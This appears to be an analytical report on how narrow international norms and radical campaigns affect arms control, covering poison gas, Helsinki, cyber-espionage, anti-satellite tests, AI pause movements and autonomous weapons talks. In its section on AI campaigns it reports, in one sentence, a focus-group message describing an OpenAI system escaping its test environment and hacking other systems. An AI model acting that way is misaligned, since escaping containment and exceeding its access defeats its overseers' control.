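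The protocol failed its first tests. Italy had already ratified it when its aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China. Yet in the Second World War the main armies in Europe did not use gas against each other on any large scale, although they had plenty of it. Fear of retaliation probably mattered most, and many officers thought gas slowed down their own troops. The norm gave armies with these motives a clear line to keep to. President Roosevelt declared in 1943 that the United States would use gas only if its enemies did so first. That was roughly what the protocol required, although the United States hadn't ratified it. This restraint between armies did not protect the prisoners whom Germany murdered with gas in its camps.

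Iraq broke the protocol on a much larger scale in the 1980s, when it used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran and then against its own Kurdish citizens. An attack on the town of Halabja in March 1988 killed thousands. Other governments did little to punish Iraq, but in January 1989 representatives of 149 states met in Paris, reaffirmed the protocol and called for a complete ban. They had been negotiating one for years, partly because the 1972 convention on biological weapons committed its members to continue talks on chemical ones.

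The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993. It bans possession as well as use, and inspectors verify compliance. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in July 2023. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, but the convention is still the best example of a rule on use that grew into a comprehensive ban which the major powers accept. That growth was uneven, and it depended on a horrifying violation and on the end of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow no longer wanted their huge, ageing stockpiles.

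### Human rights in the Soviet bloc

On 1 August 1975 the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every European country signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political commitment rather than a treaty. Soviet leaders wanted the other signatories to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in return they promised to respect human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion. They had made similar promises before and apparently expected this one to have just as few consequences for them.

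Soviet newspapers printed the whole text of the Helsinki Final Act, and dissidents began to quote it. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and others founded a group in Moscow to report violations, and activists in Ukraine, Lithuania and elsewhere did the same. In January 1977, Czechoslovak dissidents published Charter 77, which asked their government to keep its word. The authorities responded with arrests. A court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp, and by September 1982 so many members of the Moscow group were in prison or exile that the rest disbanded it. Seven years after the Act was signed, its human rights promises looked like a failure.

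But the signatories had also agreed to hold follow-up meetings, where Western governments could raise the cases the dissidents had documented. At the Vienna meeting, which ended in January 1989, the Soviet Union accepted a procedure by which any participating state could demand answers from another about human rights. By then it had released Orlov and many other political prisoners. Communist governments across Eastern Europe fell later in 1989.

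Economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to send in troops probably did more to end communist rule than the Final Act did. But the accord gave opposition groups a common language and made it harder for governments to call them criminals. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui note that a 2001 study of the accord by the political scientist Daniel Thomas reached a conclusion much like theirs, that such promises by governments tend to be empty but activists can still exploit them. Moscow had most wanted the promise to respect borders, which Russia itself broke when it annexed Crimea in 2014.

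### Commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage, or knowingly help others do so. The promise was narrow, because it left both countries free to spy on each other's governments and armed forces. The other members of the G20 endorsed the same principle less than two months later.

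Chinese hacking did fall. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by an American security company, examined 262 break-ins by 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or supported Chinese interests. The monthly count fell from more than 70 break-ins in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that the number of active groups dropped from 60 or 70 in 2013 to 13 in the months after the agreement. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

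But close to half of the decline came before July 2015, before there was any agreement. FireEye dates the start of the decline to the middle of 2014 and suggests several causes. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for themselves. In May 2014 the United States had indicted five Chinese officers for commercial espionage, and in the weeks before the summit it was preparing sanctions. The agreement may have been more a result of this pressure than a cause of the decline.

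Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, adds that the hackers may have become better at hiding or choosier about their targets, and that companies may have improved their defences. A fall in hacking also wouldn't show that China had kept its promise, because the promise covered only theft that helped Chinese companies compete. Investigators can see that someone has copied files on navigation technology, but not whether the files end up with an army or a manufacturer.

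The improvement didn't last. In spring 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of breaking the agreement, in a report that helped lead to tariffs on Chinese goods. *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) reports that the State Department was more cautious that July and said it might seek further talks. By November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency was saying that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, though he also said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to Reuters' *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*. C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018) reports that he thought China's conduct had worsened over the previous year.

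According to an analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Beijing had always meant to continue and only wanted to stop getting caught. Another possible explanation is that relations declined, and China had less to gain from keeping its promise to the United States once the two countries were in a trade war. Either way, the restraint depended on pressure from Washington. China had no equivalent of the Moscow dissidents to hold its government to the agreement, and no third country had much reason to do so.

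### Missile tests against satellites

In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. Five months earlier Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. The United States gave up little by making the promise, because it had already shown in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite, and it has more satellites to lose than any other country. It kept its missiles and remained free to develop other ways of attacking satellites.

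More than thirty countries made the same promise in the following two years, including Canada, Japan, Britain, France and the rest of the European Union. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution supporting it by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, only the United States has made the promise. China and Russia voted against the resolution, and India abstained. Most of the supporters gave up something they couldn't do, so their number is weak evidence of a growing norm.

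No country is known to have carried out a destructive test of this kind in the first three years after the pledge, and such a test, unlike commercial hacking, is impossible to hide. That isn't strong evidence of restraint, because these tests were already rare. China carried out one in 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. Countries also have another reason to avoid them, since the debris endangers their own satellites.

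China and Russia refused the pledge, objecting that it was too narrow. Since 2008 they have proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space. The United States rejects that treaty because it has no means of verification and wouldn't stop anyone from building ground-based anti-satellite missiles. So in this case two major powers prefer the broader rule. Each side's proposal would mainly restrict the weapons that side fears most.

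### When a first step becomes the last

Critics of narrow norms fear that a modest promise makes a stronger one less likely. If governments forbid one practice, they imply that similar practices are acceptable. Governments can also point to the promise when voters ask for more, and diplomats who spent years negotiating it may have no energy or goodwill left for the next step. Hathaway's work on human rights treaties supports this concern, and critics of the 1963 partial test ban say it relieved pressure for a full ban.

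| Promise | What it left out | Did states add it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Production, stockpiles and, for many states, retaliation | Yes, in 1993 |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Any procedure for questioning a government about violations | Yes, in 1989 |
| US–China hacking agreement (2015) | Espionage for military and political purposes | No |
| US pledge on anti-satellite tests (2022) | The missiles themselves and other ways to attack satellites | No |

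Of these four cases, the hacking agreement best supports the critics. American companies had complained about stolen trade secrets, and the agreement covered only that kind of theft. It also confirmed a distinction the US government had long made between stealing for profit, which the government condemned, and spying for national security, which it did itself. China could therefore break into government networks without violating the agreement.

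The history of poison gas offers evidence for both sides. For decades after 1925, the protocol allowed governments to build up chemical arsenals as long as they didn't use them first, and by the end of the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of tonnes each. The United States also used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and argued that the protocol didn't cover them. But the limit on use didn't stop governments from seeking a broader ban. At a disarmament conference in the early 1930s, they discussed banning preparations for gas warfare as well, but the attempt failed because the whole conference collapsed after Germany walked out.

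Defenders of narrow norms reply that their critics compare each promise with a stronger one that was unattainable at the time. This is convincing for hacking and for Helsinki, since neither Washington nor Beijing would have agreed to stop spying altogether, and Soviet leaders would never have signed a binding treaty with inspectors in 1975. It is less convincing for the long periods afterwards. Once a stronger rule becomes possible, governments comfortable with the existing one have a reason to delay, and an observer can't easily tell whether they are waiting for the right moment or don't intend to act at all.

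In the two cases where the promise grew, people kept demanding more, and governments had to answer them at meetings. The Helsinki signatories agreed in the text to meet again in 1977, and the 1972 convention obliged its members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. The hacking agreement also set up regular talks between ministers, but these were private and involved only the two governments, so outsiders could not use them to press for a stronger rule.

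## Do absolutist campaigns help or hurt more moderate ones?

The promises on human rights and poison gas grew stronger because people kept demanding more than governments had agreed to. But such demands can also frighten governments away from a modest step, or embarrass the people negotiating it. In the 1980s the sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term radical flank effect for how a movement's most demanding groups affect its moderate ones. The effect is positive if moderates gain support or concessions because of the radicals, and negative if they lose them.

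Most studies of public opinion find that radical campaigns have small positive effects on moderate ones. However, these effects come mainly from disruptive methods, whereas campaigns to ban a weapon or a kind of AI usually pursue their radical demands peacefully.

### Contrast, threat and association

Radicals can help moderates through contrast. Someone who has just heard a demand to abolish nuclear weapons may find a test ban reasonable. Radicals can also help through threat, if a government or company makes a deal with the moderates because it fears that the radicals might win. They hurt moderates through association, when opponents treat the movement as a single group and blame moderates for what the radicals say or do.

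A threat works only if the other side thinks a deal would make the radicals less likely to win. Suppose a company expects a ban to cost it 100 and a narrow rule to cost it 10. Let p be the chance of a ban if it refuses the narrow rule, and r the chance if it accepts. The company gains by accepting when:

(p − r) × 100 > 10, or p − r > 0.10

The company should accept a deal that would cut the chance of a ban from, say, 30 to 10 percent, but refuse if campaigners would carry on regardless and the chance would fall only to 25 percent. Moderates therefore benefit most from radicals who are strong enough to worry the other side and whose support would fade after a deal. The threat of a ban is weak for nuclear weapons because a nuclear power can decline to sign the treaty.

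### Donations to civil rights groups

In the 1960s many commentators thought that militant black activists were turning white Americans against the whole civil rights movement. Haines (1984) tested this by examining donations to seven major civil rights organisations, as Waging Nonviolence (2022) describes. He found that white donors gave more to moderate groups such as the NAACP while other groups were becoming more radical. "Radical" was a relative label that at first included Martin Luther King's own organisation.

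Haines later expanded the argument into a book. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, explains that Haines tested it by measuring income from outside the movement, including donations from churches, trade unions, foundations and corporations. This measure is concrete, but it doesn't show whether the moderates won the laws they wanted. The donors and the radicals may also have been reacting to the same events, such as police attacks on peaceful marchers. Or the radicals may have turned to harsher tactics because the moderates were already getting most of the attention.

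Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) studied a much more extreme kind of flank, armed groups. They compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought goals such as overthrowing a government, some with an armed flank and some without. The armed groups did not make the nonviolent campaigns more likely to succeed. They may have hurt the campaigns indirectly, because fewer people took part in those with an armed flank, and smaller campaigns failed more often.

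### Radical methods and radical demands

Real radical groups often combine extreme demands with extreme methods, so it is hard to tell which affects moderates. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, separated the two in online experiments with 2,772 Americans. In the first of two experiments, participants read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. Either the group held peaceful marches, or it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The second experiment used climate groups, and the radical demand was to end all fossil fuel use within a year.

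Radical methods raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 in the second. Both gains are about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. They are unlikely to be due to chance, but few people would have changed their minds. Participants saw the moderate group as less radical after reading about the disruptive one, which fits the contrast explanation. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

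Radical demands had no reliable effect on support for the moderate group. The average scores for each version of the first group show this:

| First group's methods and demand | Support for the moderate animal rights group (1–7) | Support for the moderate climate group (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, moderate demand | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Peaceful, radical demand | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Disruptive, moderate demand | 5.32 | 73.5 |
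| Disruptive, radical demand | 5.17 | 72.8 |

A typical ban campaign belongs in the second row. Support for the moderate group was higher in that row than in the first, by 0.22 points in one experiment and 1.8 points in the other. If the groups of participants were about equal in size, the margins of error are roughly 0.3 and 4 points, so both differences could easily be due to chance. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that a peaceful ban campaign will make moderates either more or less popular.

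In the animal rights experiment, making a radical demand cut a group's own support from 4.46 to 2.53, a larger drop than disruptive methods caused.

The design probably favours contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other and nobody tried to convince them that the groups were the same. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also always compared the effect of a radical group with that of a second moderate group, so they can't say what would have happened if the moderates had been alone. And although the disruptive groups helped moderate organisations, they had no effect on participants' plans to eat less meat or their support for climate policies. Campaigners for a treaty need people to support the treaty itself, not just like the organisation that proposes it.

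### A motorway blockade

In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, a research organisation that knew about the protest in advance, had the polling company YouGov survey the same people before and after. Among the 1,415 who answered both times, support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent.

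A UN climate conference opened the day before the blockade began, and its coverage could have raised support for any environmental group. The researchers therefore checked whether support had risen most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. It had, but the link was weak. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Even if this link is causal, it explains only about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support, so something else may have caused most of the rise.

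Support for climate policies also rose, but not because of greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. People who became more aware of the group became slightly less supportive of the policies, although this could be chance. Some evidence suggested that sceptics became more sceptical and supporters more supportive.

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, conclude that surveys around real events have supported the flank effect only "to a very small extent". They find that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's climate targets, and that it made new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue, which politicians had to address. Its effects on support for the climate movement and on repression of protest are less clear. Newspapers wrote about Just Stop Oil far more than about its moderate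 rivals, but mostly in stories about disorder and crime.

Other research on disruptive protest is divided. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in six experiments that extreme protests made people identify less with the cause, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, in Australia and Britain, in which extreme protest alienated people from the activists without reducing support for the wider climate movement. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a test in which people who had read a real news article about such protests were more likely than non-readers to mention the environment as an important issue.

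### The test ban movement and the nuclear freeze

In 1957 American opponents of nuclear testing founded two organisations. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) campaigned for a negotiated end to tests through newspaper advertisements and lobbying. The Committee for Non-Violent Action protested by breaking the law. In 1958 four of its supporters tried to sail a small boat, the *Golden Rule*, into the American test zone in the Pacific, and the authorities arrested them in Hawaii.

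SANE grew quickly that year, but fear of fallout was growing too, so nobody can say how much the sailors helped. The moderates had better access to governments. Norman Cousins, one of SANE's leaders, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev before the 1963 treaty and later helped organise public support for its ratification.

Opponents of the movement against nuclear tests tried to discredit it by linking it to communism. In 1960 a US senator accused SANE, a group in the movement, of sheltering communists. Its leaders then barred communists from membership, and many local activists left in protest. In December 1962 a congressional committee questioned members of another group, Women Strike for Peace, about communist influence. The women answered cheerfully and refused to exclude anyone, and newspapers mocked the committee. Purging radicals may therefore harm moderates more than their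 opponents' accusations do.

The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s is a better example of threat. Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A freeze would have left both arsenals in place, but it went far beyond what either government was negotiating. About a million people demonstrated in New York on 12 June 1982, and that autumn voters approved freeze proposals in nine of the ten states that voted on them. President Reagan suggested that people who wanted to weaken America had inspired the movement. The House of Representatives nevertheless passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, though the Senate rejected one later that year.

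Politicians who disliked the nuclear freeze looked for a milder alternative. Two senators drafted a resolution for a freeze that would follow deep cuts, and Reagan endorsed it. In 1983 moderates in Congress agreed to vote for a new missile, the MX, only if the administration took a more flexible position in arms talks. The administration then adopted their "build-down" proposal, which would have required each side to retire more warheads than it added. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf concluded in a 1998 book that protest had helped push the administration into negotiations.

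The freeze movement had less influence on what the negotiations achieved. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union froze its arsenal, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks in late 1983. In December 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By then the movement had lost most of its strength, and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow. Reagan had also come to dislike nuclear weapons for reasons of his own. The 1987 treaty was close to an offer he had made in 1981, which many protesters had dismissed as a trick.

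This fits the statistical studies of American antinuclear and peace movements that Berglund and colleagues summarise. Protest rarely changed policy by itself, but it could contribute when public opinion was favourable and the movement had political allies. The freeze campaign had both in 1982, and its moderate allies in Congress had votes that Reagan needed.

### The nuclear ban treaty and its moderate rivals

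When the UN conference adopted the nuclear ban treaty in July 2017, the United States, Britain and France said it would divide countries further. Critics feared above all that it would divide the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because only some of them would now see possession itself as illegitimate.

There is little sign that disputes about the ban helped to wreck the NPT's review conferences, as they should have if the ban had seriously damaged the NPT. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, two years before the ban treaty existed. In 2022 Russia blocked the final document over passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, although the draft also acknowledged the ban treaty. The 2026 conference failed mainly because of a dispute about Iran.

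The division is also older than the ban treaty. Many non-nuclear states turned to a ban because they thought the nuclear powers were ignoring their promise in the NPT to negotiate disarmament. But every government then had to decide whether to support the ban, which was awkward for countries that support disarmament but rely on American protection. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations, after pressure from its parliament, and it cast the only vote against the treaty.

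Sweden offers the best evidence that the ban prompted moderate initiatives. It voted for the ban treaty in 2017 and then had to decide whether to sign, while its defence cooperation with the United States was growing. In June 2019 it launched the Stockholm Initiative with 15 other non-nuclear states, including allies of the United States such as Germany and Japan, and supporters of the ban such as New Zealand. A month later, the Swedish government announced that it would not sign the treaty for the time being. The initiative gave it another way to show that it took disarmament seriously. In 2020 the group proposed 22 "stepping stones" towards disarmament, modest measures such as extending New START.

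The United States also started a dialogue on creating the conditions for disarmament, which first met in July 2019. American officials presented it as a more realistic path than a ban. But similar moderate groups had existed before the ban campaign took off. Japan and Australia founded one in 2010, and NPT members had agreed on lists of practical steps in 2000 and 2010. The ban probably gave governments a stronger reason to start new initiatives, though the ideas were mostly old.

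The initiatives achieved little. The United States and Russia extended New START in February 2021, but mainly because Biden had replaced Trump. So the ban treaty's flank effect on diplomacy looks positive but small, and it shows up more in proposals than in changes to nuclear policy.

A ban can do more harm to negotiations on a narrower rule when the ban's members also have a vote on that rule. In 2011 the United States promoted a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. China and India, which had also stayed out of the ban on cluster munitions, were willing to accept it. About 50 countries, most of them supporters of the ban, refused, arguing that a weaker rule would make the newer weapons look legitimate. The convention requires consensus, so their refusal was enough to block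 the protocol.

Supporters of the ban protected its standard by refusing the protocol, but this left the United States, Russia and China free to use even their oldest cluster munitions, which tend to leave the most unexploded bomblets. Such weapons have often killed civilians since, so the refusal is hard to justify unless the stigma it protected restrained these powers more than the protocol would have.

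### Campaigns to pause AI

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, made the best-known radical demand about AI in March 2023, in an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) concludes that the letter did not lead to a pause but encouraged discussion of regulation and safety audits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts what followed, including a declaration on the risks of advanced AI that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that November and new government institutes to test AI systems.

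The order of events fits a positive flank effect, since governments took up testing after others had demanded a pause. But ChatGPT had reached the public only four months before the letter, so governments might have acted anyway. No country is known to have adopted a moderate measure specifically to avoid a pause.

Activist groups now differ in demands and methods. PauseAI organises legal protests calling for a halt to development of the most advanced systems. Stop AI, founded in 2024, is the most radical group in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* and is best known for civil disobedience. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares its approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. The experiments on other movements suggest that Stop AI is more likely than PauseAI both to make moderate groups look reasonable and to alienate people from itself.

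The public does not seem to find PauseAI's demand very radical. In a mid-2025 survey of 1,509 American adults, 67 percent favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. An absolutist campaign can hardly make moderate proposals look more reasonable by contrast to people who agree with the campaign. The contrast may work better on companies and officials, many of whom regard a pause as extreme.

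Support for a halt falls when people have a milder choice. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters in the United States, which asked them to choose between pairs of policies:

| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
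| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

The survey also asked about a ban on local data centres. Support for it was 57 percent when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, but 38 percent when the alternative included safety rules. This shows how a moderate proposal affects support for a ban, whereas a flank effect is the effect of a radical campaign on a moderate one. Still, the result suggests that the threat of a ban could help moderates, because a company that believed these numbers would have reason to accept safety standards if it thought blocking them might lead to a ban.

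Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a report on American focus groups in July and August 2026, suggests that incidents may help moderates more than radical campaigners do. In the first round, the organisers cited warnings by Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which failed to convince conservatives that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the second round, they described how an OpenAI system had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, which was much more persuasive. Participants in the first round supported the six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The report mentions no test of a ban or pause message.

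Ban campaigns often emphasise the danger of extinction, but that may not be the best way to mobilise people. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then said how willing they were to act. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. In February 2026 PauseAI's British branch helped to organise a march in London that PauseAI (2026) called the largest protest specifically about AI. It drew just over 300 people, too few to threaten a government much.

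Campaigners and policy specialists disagree about whether a larger movement would help. PauseAI says that a member of the European Parliament told its activists that she agreed with them but could not act without public support. If other politicians feel the same way, a pause campaign could help moderate ones by showing that voters care about AI at all. But the evidence here is one politician's remark, reported by the campaigners themselves. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues against trying to create a constituency of such voters.

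AI campaigners have most reason to worry about being associated with people who threaten or commit violence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 over an alleged threat from a person described as a senior member of Stop AI, and that both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. After a later attack, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned that attack too. Opponents can use such cases against anyone who calls AI dangerous, including people who only want safety testing. No one has published measurements of whether either incident reduced support for moderate groups.

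### How to test the effect for AI

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether calls to pause or ban AI change support for moderate rules. A good test would randomly assign people to read about a peaceful campaign for a ban, a disruptive campaign for the same ban, a peaceful campaign for safety testing, or no campaign, then ask them all to judge the same bill on safety testing. Some participants should answer a week later, and some should first see a company lobbyist call the bill a step towards a ban, as real opponents would.

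An experiment on how absolutist campaigns affect moderate ones should measure support for a ban separately from support for milder rules, since one campaign could raise support for a ban and lower support for milder rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI down separately from support for banning advanced AI.

An experiment would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as those Simpson and colleagues found, and about 3,200 if the effect were half that size. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for experiments on AI messages, planned for around 1,600 participants and eight versions of the message in each country. That leaves at most 200 people per version, too few to detect a typical flank effect.

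Surveys of the public also can't show how officials react, and officials decide what governments will sign. Researchers could run a similar experiment with legislators' staff, or compare drafts of AI bills from before and after a ban was proposed. The most convincing evidence would be a record of a minister or company executive privately agreeing to a modest rule because they feared a ban.

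## What have the treaty campaign and the voluntary principles on autonomous weapons each achieved?

For more than a decade campaigners have sought a treaty on autonomous weapons, while the United States and several middle powers have promoted voluntary principles. About two-thirds of the world's governments now support a treaty, and in 2026 they agreed with the major powers on an outline of a possible rule. The most concrete result of the voluntary approach is a review procedure inside the Pentagon, but international support for the principles is shrinking. There is no public evidence that either approach has made an army give up an autonomous weapon it wanted.

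### From a total ban to a partial one

A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. It wanted states to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons by treaty before armies came to depend on them. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up the subject the same year. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then handed the work to a formal group of governmental experts.

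The proposed ban made little progress there. In 2018 only 26 of the 88 countries taking part supported a total ban, Meduza (2018) reported, and the United States, Russia, Japan and Israel were among those that did not. The participants also failed to agree on a much milder proposal from France and Germany for a political declaration on the key role of humans in using these weapons, although Russia was ready to accept it.

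The campaign now asks for less. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. These demands are easier to reconcile with the weapons militaries already own. Warships have long carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without an operator choosing each target, and few navies would give them up.

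Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted 40 countries in favour of new law in December 2021. By August 2026 there were 130, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). But these counts include governments regardless of what they want the law to forbid. China was among the 40, although it wanted to ban only the use of these weapons. In 2022 it proposed a definition under which a weapon would be unacceptable only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it was running. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban based on this definition and keep nearly everything it is developing.

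### Four years of votes at the United Nations

The CCW makes decisions by consensus, but the UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, and its First Committee has approved one on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | Committee vote (for, against, abstaining) | What the resolution requested |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
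| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | That the CCW finish its draft elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | Negotiation of an instrument |

Russia voted against the first three resolutions. India opposed the 2023 resolution, according to the United Nations, and abstained in 2024. China and Israel abstained in both years. The United States supported the first two resolutions but joined Russia in opposing the third. The full Assembly still adopted the third by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

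Some countries that usually support humanitarian law abstained in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Ukraine, Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania among the abstentions. The next year, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Countries that fear a Russian attack seem reluctant to give up weapons, whether mines or autonomous weapons, that might offset Russia's larger army.

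Most governments that voted yes gave up nothing by doing so. The 2024 resolution led to two days of talks in May 2025, which officials from 96 countries attended, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). The 2025 resolution did not schedule another round. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called the resolution "a modest approach" and regretted that it did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiating.

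### The text of September 2026

Meanwhile the CCW's expert group was working on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, first circulated in 2024. By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text, up from 42 a year earlier. The group adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026, so neither the United States nor Russia blocked it.

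The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, where In den Bosch described the text. The text describes what makes a weapon a lethal autonomous one, confirms that the laws of war apply to such weapons, and calls for human judgment and control to ensure that their use complies with the law. It also lists ways to reduce risk and contains provisions on responsibility. France's delegate said that the text confirmed the approach of prohibiting some systems and regulating others.

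Delegates made concessions to reach consensus. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and took out a requirement that a human check AI-identified targets before an attack. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, which reposts an article by the German site heise online, notes that the text has no provisions on whether a weapon is traceable, predictable or reliable. Italy's delegate mentioned that humans may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". Indirect control might mean only that an officer set some limits before launching the weapon.

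The text is still the most specific one on autonomous weapons that the major powers have accepted together. The American delegate praised its description of these weapons, saying the group had long been unable to produce one. Governments that objected to negotiating because nobody had defined the weapons will now find that harder to argue.

### What the two-year mandate says

The review conference in November 2026 had to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a treaty and finishing it within a year. The conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international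 'killer robots' pact*.

The group's earlier mandates show how slowly the task has grown:

| Year of mandate | The expert group's task |
|---|---|
| 2021 | To "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | To "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | To "elaborate by consensus" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding |

The group's mandate uses the same verb in 2026 as in 2021, but the group must now produce an instrument instead of possible measures. That is progress, although no government has promised to accept a treaty and any of the 128 members can still block one.

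Russia resisted most. On the first day it objected to observers taking part, including the European Union and civil society groups, which forced the members to meet informally, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. It had used the same tactic at the CCW's annual meeting two years earlier, according to Varella (2024) in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*. The procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the convention's existing rules on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Russia's delegate had said in September that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

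The United States was more cooperative but opposed binding rules and wanted five years for the work. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Israel also opposed binding rules. In September, India had asked for a mandate that allowed enough time for further deliberation and had warned against stigmatising new technologies. China was among the countries that supported, or were willing to support, a new protocol, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays reporting by the Guardian.

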